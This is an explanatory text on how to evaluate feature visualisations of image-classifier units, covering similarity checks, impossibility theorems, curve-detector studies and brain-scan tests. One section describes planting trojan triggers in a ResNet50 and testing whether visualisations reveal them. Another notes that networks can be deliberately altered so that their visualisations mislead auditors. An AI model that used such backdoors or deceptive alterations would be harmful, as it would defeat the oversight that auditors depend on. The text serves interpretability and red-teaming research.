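The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each activation with its rank within the layer and measures how well the two lists of ranks agree. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranks are useful here because visualisations often produce much higher activations than photographs, and multiplying every activation by ten leaves the ranks unchanged.

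If $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$ are the three average correlations, the score for a layer is

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

An invented layer with only five units shows the calculation. The last column gives each image's rank correlation with the first cat photograph.

| Image | Activations of the five units | Correlation |
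|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | n/a |
| Second cat photograph | 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cat visualisation | 6, 12, 1, 9, 3 | 0.6 |

The visualisation scores (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5, so it is halfway between an unrelated photograph and another photograph of a cat. Images of different classes still share some features, so the aeroplane's correlation is above zero, and the scale starts at 0.3 for that reason.

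### The result for InceptionV1

Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each. They compared activations in 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 activations. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample.

The score stayed close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. A score near 0 means that a visualisation is about as dissimilar to photographs of its own class as photographs of other classes are. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result. The published curve averages each layer with its neighbours, so the point where the rise begins is approximate.

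These images were transformation-robust. According to the appendix, Geirhos and colleagues made all the paper's visualisations with Lucent's default shifts, rotations and changes of scale, followed by a crop to the central 224 pixels. Each run normally took 512 steps and used Lucent's default Fourier parameterisation.

An image can therefore keep a class output active under the usual transformations while the network processes it quite differently from a photograph. But Geirhos and colleagues did not run the check on images made without transformations, so the result does not show whether or how transformations change the score.

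### What a low score shows

Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and simple textures, so a picture with strange colours could score badly there and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in such low-level features. They object to the mismatch in later layers, whose channels respond to more complex patterns and parts of objects. If a picture explains how the network recognises cats, at least these later layers should respond to it much as they do to photographs of cats.

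A reviewer asked whether the pictures fail simply because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two ends of the scale with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, which lose about 10 to 15% of their accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity alone lowered similarity, photographs of the same class in these collections should also produce dissimilar activations. But these photographs remained much more similar to each other than visualisations were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

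This control rules out an effect from the mild unfamiliarity of a new photograph, but not a larger effect from unnatural colours and contrast, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Drawings of the same classes would be a useful further control, because a drawing can show a cat correctly without looking like a photograph. If drawings also scored close to 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be weak evidence about whether a picture contains the right features.

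The check could also give a lower score because it compares activations position by position, so a channel that detects fur counts as different if the fur is in another part of the image. Photographs in ImageNet often have one object near the centre, whereas visualisations often repeat an object across the whole picture. Averaging each channel over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much of the mismatch comes from this difference in layout.

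Backgrounds cause a similar problem. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because many contain sky. A visualisation showing only the wings would lack sky, and could score lower even if the wings were exactly what the class output responds to.

The scale is also unreliable in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the two averages differed by less than 0.01, but kept layers just above that limit. If the averages were 0.115 and 0.100, a change of only 0.0075 in the visualisations' correlation would move the score by 0.5. Small gaps are most likely in early layers, since two photographs of cats rarely have the same edges in the same places.

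These problems weaken the evidence from any single layer, but the main finding stands because the low scores continue well into the network. The paper's title for its result is a fair warning that the optimiser reached the class output by a different route from the usual one. The finding is strong evidence against treating a visualisation as a typical input, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the picture contains a feature the unit uses.

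### Why a high score is not enough

The rise in the last third is only weak evidence that the network treats the pictures like natural images. The program optimises each picture to activate a class output, so the layers just before that output must produce activations that raise the class score. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in later layers can result from different processing in earlier ones.

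Even a high score in every layer would not show that a picture is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the network much as photographs do, and so pass the check, even though the cow plays no part in the unit's response. Photographs that strongly activate a unit also pass, almost by definition, but can still mislead people about what causes the response. They therefore call passing the check necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualisation. Given the effects of layout and background, it may not be strictly necessary either.

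*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes a related distinction for attribution maps. It uses a map to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measures how much the network's activations change in each layer. Similar activations show that the internal state has stayed close to the original, but the study uses a separate intervention to test whether the output depends on the same evidence. On ResNet50, the attribution methods differed little in the early layers and more in the last block, which is another reason to report the layers separately instead of averaging them.

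### Newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new visualisation method. *VITAL*, which builds pictures by matching the activations of photographs, uses other measures in its evaluation, but two of its comparisons are relevant to the same question.

The first test compares ResNet50's activations in the layer before the class outputs. Gorgun and colleagues plotted these activations for photographs and visualisations of five dog breeds using t-SNE, a technique that arranges complex data on a flat map so that similar items tend to be close together. The photographs formed five clusters. The Fourier pictures all landed at one point away from the photographs, while VITAL's landed near the centre of the correct clusters. DeepInversion's pictures also landed in the correct clusters, even though a dog was hard to recognise in them. A late layer can therefore respond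 to a picture much as it does to a photograph, even when people struggle to recognise what the picture shows.

The second comparison is of the runner-up classes. For real tigers, ResNet50 assigned 86% probability to "tiger" and 14% to "tiger cat", and the figures for VITAL's picture were almost identical. For the MACO picture, "tiger" fell to 58% and the runner-up was "apiary" with 16%. The network classified the MACO picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. These examples suggest that the MACO pictures also contained evidence for unrelated classes, but the examples cover only two classes.

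Both comparisons use the end of the network, where the InceptionV1 pictures also did best. VITAL has a further advantage because it optimises for similar activations there. This does not guarantee that it would pass the full check, because VITAL matches how often each channel is strongly or weakly active, regardless of position, while the check compares individual positions.

For MACO, Fel and colleagues used a distance to class photographs that does cover intermediate layers. *Sparks of Explainability* calls it a plausibility score. It can show that one method's images are closer to photographs than another's. Judging whether either method's images are close also requires the distances between photographs of the same class and of different classes, as in the check.

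### What a maximum reveals about a function

The check tests one method on one network. Geirhos and colleagues also asked a broader mathematical question about how much we could infer from a perfectly optimised picture about a unit's response to other images.

The unit is treated as a function *a* that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. The optimiser finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and reports those activations, $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$. Someone then uses this information to predict *a*(*x*) for a new image *x*.

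One strategy ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$. Its error is never more than half the range. The first theorem states that, without strong knowledge about the unit, no strategy can guarantee anything better. For any strategy and any unit, there is another unit *a*′ with the same two pictures and the same two activations for which the prediction $\hat{a}$ satisfies

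$$\max_x \left|a'(x) - \hat{a}(x)\right| \ge \frac{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}{2}.$$

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, and two units both have their lowest activation, 0, at a brightness of 0.2 and their highest, 1, at 0.8. The first unit stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The second starts rising at a brightness of 0.2, climbs steadily to 1 at 0.5 and stays there. (Giving the flat parts a tiny slope would make each peak unique.) At a brightness of 0.5, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. Both units have the same visualisations, so any strategy must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

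A second theorem covers an easier question, whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The same two units show that this can also be impossible to tell.

### Going through the function classes

Knowing something about the function in advance might rule out the troublesome second unit. The table lists the assumptions Geirhos and colleagues examined. The answers are the same for exact predictions and for those within a small error.

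| What is known about the unit | Can the activation be predicted? | Can one tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises the average error on some data | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
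| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that predictions are not guaranteed to be correct, although some may be. Except in special cases such as constant functions, every unit in the class has a counterpart with the same visualisation for which the prediction would be wrong.

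The two units in the one-pixel example are piecewise linear, and a neural network can reproduce them exactly, so knowing that a unit belongs to a network does not help. They are also monotonic, so brightening the pixel never lowers their activation. If a unit responds this way to every pixel of a larger image, an entirely white image is always a maximum, whatever else the unit does, and the picture can be useless.

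A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the activation can change, which rules out sudden jumps. In the example, the activation rises by 1 over a distance of 0.6, an average rate of 1.67, while each unit has a steepest slope of 3.33. Both units are therefore possible unless the limit is below twice the average rate. Standard image classifiers probably don't come close to meeting this condition. Suppose changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 takes a class probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The limit must then be at least 12.75, but it would have to be below 2 to rule out such units when the activation rises by 1 between entirely opposite images. Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to respond more gradually to changes in the image, so their visualisations may be more reliable.

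A convex function curves upwards, like a bowl. Suppose its minimum is 0 at a brightness of 0 and its maximum is 1 at a brightness of 1. It could rise in a straight line, or stay at 0 until a brightness of 0.5 and then rise in a straight line to 1. At a brightness of 0.7, the first function is 0.7 and the second is 0.4, on opposite sides of the midpoint of the range. Convexity allows somewhat better predictions, since the theorem's lower bound on the error falls from half the range to a quarter.

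The result for weighted sums is perhaps the most surprising, because weighted sums are so simple. Take an image with two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and define a pixel's darkness as 1 minus its brightness. The first unit's activation is 0.95 times the brightness of the first pixel plus 0.05 times the darkness of the second. The second unit swaps the two weights. Both units respond most strongly when the first pixel is white and the second is black, so their visualisations are identical. But when both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.95 and the second's is 0.05. The visualisation shows whether each pixel should be bright or dark to raise a unit's activation, but not how much each pixel matters.

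A constraint can sometimes supply the missing information. If the optimiser must keep the image's magnitude fixed, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method, the image that maximises a weighted sum is proportional to the sum's weights. The first unit's picture then differs from grey mainly in the first pixel, and the second unit's mainly in the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction possible in this case. So the theorems do not show that constraints are useless, although real units are much more complicated than weighted sums.

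### Whether averaging over transformations helps

The theorems concern the image that maximises *a*(*x*), whereas transformation robustness maximises *F*(*x*), the average over transformed copies. Geirhos and colleagues expect their results to extend to many variants of the maximum, as long as the method does not narrow down the possible functions too much. They do not prove this for an average over transformations, so the argument below is not an established result.

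We learn more from a high average activation across transformed copies of an image than from a single high activation. If activations lie between 0 and 1 and the best image has an average of 0.9, at most 20% of its transformed copies can have an activation below 0.5. The high activation therefore cannot depend on one exact alignment.

Averaging also limits how fast *F* can change when the image shifts. With horizontal jitter of up to 8 pixels, *F* averages 17 positions. Moving the image by one pixel replaces only one of them, so apart from effects at the borders, *F* changes by at most 1/17. This resembles the known limit in the table, but it applies only to the average and only to shifts, not to changes in content such as a wheel becoming a face.

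Suppose one unit responds to wheels and, slightly less strongly, to faces. A second unit is identical except that it ignores faces. Ignoring faces cannot raise a unit's average response to the transformed copies of any image, and it doesn't change the average for the best wheel image as long as none of that image's copies looks like a face. Both units therefore have the same transformation-robust visualisation, but they respond differently to photographs of people. The transformations show how a unit responds to slightly altered versions of the picture, but very little about how it responds to other kinds of image.

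### Whether the theorems matter for trained networks

One objection to the theorems is that nobody needs a guarantee for every possible function. Networks trained on photographs may rarely contain the units that make predictions fail. Under the theorems, a prediction also counts as bad if it is badly wrong for a single image, even one that no camera would produce.

The row for networks that minimise error does not resolve this objection. That row requires only that the function be the best answer for some set of data, and the proof uses data chosen to suit the function. Training on millions of photographs is a much more specific condition.

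The theorems also apply to explanations that use real photographs, because two units can have the same ten most activating photographs and respond differently to others. Yet people predict responses quite well from such photographs, and better than chance from synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this does not contradict the theorems, since the way a person interprets pictures may work for some units and fail for others. That is correct, but people predict well across many units, which suggests that such failures are not typical, at least for photographs at the extremes of activation.

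However, the counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Units with several unrelated preferences, like the one that responds to both wheels and faces, also occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units that would mislead a viewer. Until this is known, a viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether the unit is one of them.

They did test one prediction of the theory, that simpler units should be easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during optimisation. Human predictions tended to be better for units whose paths were straighter at the beginning (rank correlation −0.36, *p* = 0.001). The relationship weakened over longer paths, and a second measure of straightness showed no relationship (0.02, *p* = 0.86),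 so they call the evidence preliminary.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski recorded how often each feature of a diffusion model was among the most active at each step. For one feature, the strongest visualisation came from a step at which it was less often active. How strongly an optimiser can activate a feature is evidently a poor guide to how often the feature is active in normal use.

People can also deliberately alter a network so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on natural images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other outsiders not to rely on visualisations when they audit a model that someone else trained. For ordinary research they, like Crook, recommend using visualisations for exploration, not confirmation.

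## Confirming a feature by independent means

A visualisation can suggest a hypothesis about a unit, but testing that hypothesis requires evidence that the optimiser did not produce. The best evidence comes from tests the hypothesis could fail, such as measuring the unit's response to photographs that should not activate it.

### From a picture to a tested claim

The procedure below starts where visualisation normally ends. Each step can establish something that recognising fur or wheels in a picture cannot.

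1. Make several visualisations that differ as much as possible. If the unit stays highly active when something disappears from the picture, the unit does not need it.
2. Write down what should activate the unit and what should not. "Fur of any colour, with or without a dog" can turn out to be wrong, whereas "something to do with dogs" hardly can.
3. Collect real images from the whole range of activations, and label them without knowing how strongly each one activates the unit. They show how the unit behaves in normal use and may reveal a second, weaker preference.
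4. Build new test images that vary the suspected feature and keep everything else the same. They separate the feature from things that usually appear with it.
5. Alter the input or the network and measure the effect. Removing the feature from a photograph tests whether the unit depends on it. Switching off the unit tests whether the network's output depends on the unit.

Li and colleagues followed part of this route when an odd texture led them to test photographs of grass and of covered balls.

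### Making pictures that differ

Running the optimiser several times often gives nearly the same picture. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises a batch of images together and penalises similarity between them:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \sum_i a(x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}.$$

The list $g_i$ has one entry for each pair of channels in a layer, calculated by multiplying the two channels' activations at each position and adding up the products. Suppose a layer has only a fur channel and an eye channel, each with two positions. In one image, both channels have an activation of 1 at both positions, so all four entries are 2. In another, only the fur channel is active, so the entries are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The similarity between the two images is 4/(4 × 2) = 0.5, compared with 1 for identical images. Moving the whole pattern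 elsewhere leaves the entries unchanged, so the optimiser cannot reduce the similarity by shifting the same content.

The penalty can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, because they make the images differ. An extra detail in one image is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to it. A missing detail is more informative, provided the activation stays high.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain that a single best image can fail to show which changes a cell tolerates. In the visual cortex, for example, "simple cells" respond to stripes at an exact position, while "complex cells" respond to the same stripes wherever the light and dark bars fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, one position gives the strongest response, but every position gives at least 80% of that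 maximum. Activation maximisation tends to find that one position, so it produces the same kind of picture for both types of cell.

Their method rewards a large minimum distance between any two images in a batch, because the average distance can be misleading. Suppose six striped images differ only in phase, which sets where the light bars fall. The average distance is 108° whether three images have a phase of 0° and three a phase of 180°, or all six are evenly spaced. But the first batch contains only two different pictures, and its smallest distance is 0°, compared with 60° for the second.

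Cadena and colleagues applied the method to VGG-19, keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. In one layer, rewarding differences between images made the smallest distance between them 2 to 100 times larger. Units in a network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so training must have produced most of this tolerance.

Maximising a whole channel can obscure the shape a unit responds to. One unit responded to a circular pattern with rays, but a larger image optimised to activate it at every position looked like a field of slanted edges. An experimenter should therefore visualise a single neuron as well as the channel when shape might matter.

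### Dogs' heads, fur and a spoon

Channel 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 looked like a detector of dogs' heads until diverse visualisations and a photograph of a spoon suggested that it detects fur. The spoon resembled dog fur in both texture and colour, but further test images could show which of the two the channel responds to. The table gives the predictions of three hypotheses for images that an experimenter could photograph or edit.

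| Test image | Dogs' heads | Fur-like texture of any colour | Fur-like texture in dog colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's head | High | High | High |
| Close-up of a dog's back | Low | High | High |
| Smooth plastic model of a dog's head | High | Low | Low |
| The spoon | Low | High | High |
| The dog's back, recoloured blue | Low | High | Low |

An ordinary photograph of a dog, the most obvious test image, cannot distinguish the three hypotheses, but the recoloured photograph can distinguish the last two. An experimenter should decide in advance what counts as a high activation, such as a level that only one photograph in a hundred exceeds. *Feature Visualization* does not report such a test, so "mostly fur texture" is well supported only as a rough description.

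### A unit with several meanings

Another InceptionV1 unit, number 55 in layer mixed4e, shows that a picture can be accurate but incomplete. Its diverse visualisations contain cats, foxes and cars, and photographs confirm that it responds to both animal faces and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such units polysemantic and say this one responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

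*Zoom In* rejects the idea that cats and cars activate the unit through some subtle shared property, because the visualisations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a common pattern. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from the visualisations themselves. Test images that keep a car's outline but remove its shine, or the reverse, would check the claim independently.

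Suppose an experimenter had made only one picture of this unit, and it showed a cat's face. The picture could still activate the unit after every transformation, and cats' faces really do activate it. The experimenter would correctly predict that the unit responds to cats but would not expect it to respond to cars. This unit is a real counterpart to the imaginary one in the previous section that responded to wheels and faces.

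Diverse visualisations revealed the cars here, but they can miss a kind of object that produces weaker activations. For example, if a batch must stay above 90% of the maximum activation, it will not include an object that reaches only 60%. Photographs from the whole range of activations can reveal such an object if the dataset contains it.

### The curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest attempt to confirm a feature. It studies ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Visualising each neuron produces a curve at a particular angle, even when a diversity term rewards other kinds of image. The researchers claim that curves themselves cause the response, that many kinds of curve do so, that the neurons have no unrelated second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

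The neuron studied in most detail, 3b:379, is active for only 11% of the image patches in the dataset. The patches that activate it most contain curves like the one in its visualisation, but a visualisation shows only what produces the strongest activations. Flatter, tilted or otherwise imperfect curves activate the neuron more weakly, straight lines leave it near the threshold, and curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred angle inhibit it most strongly.

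To check the pattern, Cammarata labelled more than 800 patches by hand as "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" or "opposing curve", without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each band of activation, so strong responses were well represented. The labels separated clearly by activation.

Strong activations are so rare, however, that most patches labelled as curves in the full dataset would produce weak activations or none. The researchers therefore also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. Suppose that, of 1,000 patches, 900 give an activation of 0, 90 give 10 and 10 give 200. The weak activations add up to 900 and the strong ones to 2,000, so 1% of the patches account for 69% of the total activation. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

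That leaves 45% for patches without an obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. They calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the response, then used feature visualisation to turn these contributions into a picture. The pictures showed faint curves in many of the patches labelled "unrelated". This may be right, but the method is designed to draw what a curve neuron responds to, so it can't independently confirm that a photograph contains a curve. A better check would be to have a second person look for curves in enlarged patches without seeing the activations.

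#### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

In the next test, they rotated photographs that activate the neurons and recorded the whole group's activations. As a curve turned away from one neuron's preferred angle, that neuron's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve and its neighbour's rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same pattern. The test also measures how much rotation each neuron tolerates, which a visualisation cannot show. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two angles, help fill some gaps between the ten neurons' preferred angles.

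Photographs of curves differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also drew their own curves and varied the angle and curvature. Some of these simple drawings activated a neuron by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average dataset image. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Sharp corners activated them less, and the response strengthened as the corners became rounder.

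These drawings are the clearest evidence that curves cause the response. Many of the photographs that most activate 3b:379 show clocks, so the photographs alone could not rule out that it detects clocks, but it also responds to drawn arcs with no clock present. Barely visible changes in the angle or curvature of the drawings sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A neuron can therefore be easy to disturb even when it detects a genuine feature, so fragility alone does not show that a feature is an artefact.

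#### Evidence from the weights

*Zoom In* adds three arguments based on the network's weights. The connections into the neurons combine simpler line and curve detectors in a way that would detect curves. The neurons in turn feed into others that detect shapes containing curves, such as circles and spirals. The researchers could also set the weights of a small network by hand to do the same job. In the follow-up study *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that the handmade neurons respond much like the originals to drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. This shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour, which no collection of example images could establish.

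#### How much depends on visualisation

The table compares the four claims with the evidence that *Curve Detectors* mainly uses to support them.

| Claim | Main evidence | Dependence on feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Curves cause the response | Optimised images and pictures of each neuron's inputs | Strong, though the drawn curves also support it |
| Many kinds of curve work | Drawn curves | None |
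| There is no unrelated second function | Labelled photographs, pictures of the neuron's inputs and diverse visualisations | Partial |
| The group covers all angles | Rotated photographs | None |

*Zoom In* argues that feature visualisation shows causation because the optimiser added everything in the picture to increase the activation. This is too strong as a general rule, because checkerboards, diversity terms and learned priors can all add details that are irrelevant to the neuron's response to photographs. This hardly matters for the curve neurons, because the evidence that they detect curves would be strong enough without any optimised image.

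Short lines stick out at right angles from the curves in the pictures, an unexplained effect called combing. It appears in several networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The lines might reflect wheel spokes and clock markings, help the network to detect fur, or be a side effect of how the network builds a curve detector. Comparing the activation for drawn curves with and without the lines would show their effect, but choosing between these explanations would require more analysis of the weights.

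Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on these neurons but spent months. They consider this much work unnecessary for a basic description, because visualisations and dataset examples together are strong evidence and they had understood the neurons at first glance. They were right about these neurons, but the first impression of the dog-head channel was wrong. Test images are also much harder to draw for complex features. For a dog's head, *Zoom In* suggests rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles.

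### Editing photographs to make test images

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) edits a photograph to raise a unit's activation, rather than drawing an image from scratch. A penalty keeps the activations in an early layer close to those of the original photograph. At every step, the program averages over 16 random transformations, made up of crops and added noise, and applies the same transformations to the original before comparing it with the edited image.

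The edited images pass a version of the layer-similarity check that ordinary visualisations fail. On average, their activations resembled those of natural images from the same class more closely than the natural images' activations resembled each other. This makes them promising test images, because a surprising response to one is less likely to be caused by the input being unnatural.

Changes optimised to raise an activation in a photograph can mislead. When the researchers increased the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana, features of a bus appeared, although that output was among those the original photograph inhibited most. They recommend hiding changes in areas that did not contribute to the original response. For a fair test, the experimenter should also choose some edits by hand, such as removing the fur texture, because the optimiser makes only changes that raise the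 activation.

In one test, participants saw an explanation of a photograph that activated a unit for an unusual reason, then chose which of two similar photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 58.4% of the time with edited images, 55.9% with the unit's top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (*p* = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the evidence for a 2.5-point gain over photographs is weak.

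Finding out what a network uses a unit for requires changing the network, because edited photographs can only show what activates the unit. When Hilton and colleagues removed the saw feature from their game-playing agent, it lost more levels to saws, so the agent had relied on that feature to avoid them.

### Planting a feature and looking for it

In an ordinary network, there is no known correct answer for what a unit detects. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created known answers by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network output a particular wrong label when a trigger appears. For example, a smiley emoji made the network label an image "bullfrog", and a fork made it label an image "cicada".

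They planted the rules by continuing training with altered images or labels. Four triggers were small patches pasted into the image, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects worked on 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine ways of making images that might reveal the triggers. For each method, they generated 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. A separate group of 100 people for each method saw the ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods.

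Four of the methods were feature visualisations made with Lucent. Two maximised the output for the wrong answer, and two maximised inner neurons that strongly influence that output. In each pair, one method used Fourier parameterisation and the other optimised the weights of a pattern-producing network, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

The other methods came from research on attacks. TABOR reconstructs hidden triggers. Adversarial patches are stickers optimised to make a classifier give a chosen answer. Two methods made such patches with an image generator, one by adjusting the generator's internal activations and the other by retraining it. SNAFUE made patches with a generator and then searched for natural images that the network represents in a similar way.

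The table shows the percentage of people who identified the trigger, averaged over each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, pattern-producing network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
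| Class output, pattern-producing network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All images together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Casper and colleagues used random transformations for the adversarial patches, the generator-based patches and the synthetic patches that guide SNAFUE's search. Lucent applies them by default, so the four kinds of feature visualisation probably used them too. TABOR's main constraints are penalties on the size and magnitude of the trigger it reconstructs. Transformations are therefore unlikely to explain why the adjusted generator scored 47% and the Fourier visualisations no better than guessing. For example, the two visualisations of class outputs came from the same library and had the same target, but changing how the program represented the image raised the score from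 12% to 37%. The researchers did not compare any method with and without transformations, so the experiment cannot show how much transformations help.

An accurate picture can still get a low score. The "bullfrog" output responds to frogs as well as to the emoji, so a picture of a frog would be accurate but give people no clue to the trigger. The test measures whether a method reveals a particular cause that nobody suspected, which is harder than showing some genuine cause. The cats and cars example has the same problem, except that here the experimenter knows what is missing.

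The planted rules are also unusual features. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. The images did have to reveal a rare trigger among many ordinary features of the class, but people had a list of possible answers, which nobody has when studying an unfamiliar unit. With only four triggers of each type, one result can shift an average a lot. For example, 83% of people identified the fork from the class-output pictures made by the pattern-producing network, but only 4% identified the doughnut.

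Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that an improved version of the retrained generator set a new record in a later contest on the same network. Entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). One entry, Prototype Generation, optimised pixels with random transformations and only a weak penalty on fine detail. Its creators correctly guessed three of the four triggers. They found that maximising the class output in the usual way tended to hide the triggers behind the class's ordinary features, so they used a different objective.

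Two contest entries identified all four secret triggers, one of them without generating any images. That entry measured how sensitive the network was to each word in a long list, then looked for words that affected this network more than they affected a clean one. Having a clean network for comparison is a big advantage, and an experimenter studying an ordinary unit will not have one. Neither the original study nor the contest found a reliable way to reveal the style triggers.

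### Showing optimised images to people in a brain scanner

Planted triggers provide a known cause. Another independent check is to test images on a system that the optimiser could not access. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did this in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They optimised images for areas of the human visual cortex, then showed them to people in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

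The program could not compute gradients through a brain, so it used a model that predicts brain responses. To build it, the researchers recorded InceptionV3's activations from 21 layers while it processed two hours of film clips. They then fitted a weighted sum of about 78,000 activation values to the brain responses of people who had watched the same clips. For each brain area, the program maximised the model's prediction in place of a unit's activation.

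The recipe was close to the one from 2017, using Fourier parameterisation and 2,500 steps, with random crops, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling by 0.95 to 1.05. To make the images specific to each area, the researchers subtracted what the five areas had in common from each area's weights. The images for an area known to respond to faces contained recognisable parts of faces, and those for an area that responds to scenes looked like scenes.

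In both people tested, four of the five areas responded more to their own images than to images made for the other areas. The difference was statistically significant for the areas that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes in one person, but only for the face area in the other. The researchers then made images from a model averaged across four people and showed them to four others. The face and body areas again responded significantly more to their own images, as did V3, an area that handles simpler visual patterns. The difference for the scene area was not significant.

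These results rule out the possibility that the optimiser found a pattern that raised the prediction through an accident of InceptionV3, since there would then be no particular reason to expect the brain area to respond. Recognising the images cannot rule this out. The images also worked in new people, which shows that they were not tailored to one person's brain. This is similar to testing a visualisation on a separately trained network, except that a brain differs from InceptionV3 much more than another network would.

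The evidence is strongest for the face area, where the result held in both individuals and in the new group. But this evidence is about whole images, so it does not show which part of a picture caused the response. The researchers compared these images only with ones made for other areas. Ordinary photographs of faces would have been a useful comparison, since the optimised images might work no better. They also did not test images made without random transformations. Including such images for the same brain areas would show whether transformation robustness makes a pattern found in a model more likely to also work in the system the model represents.
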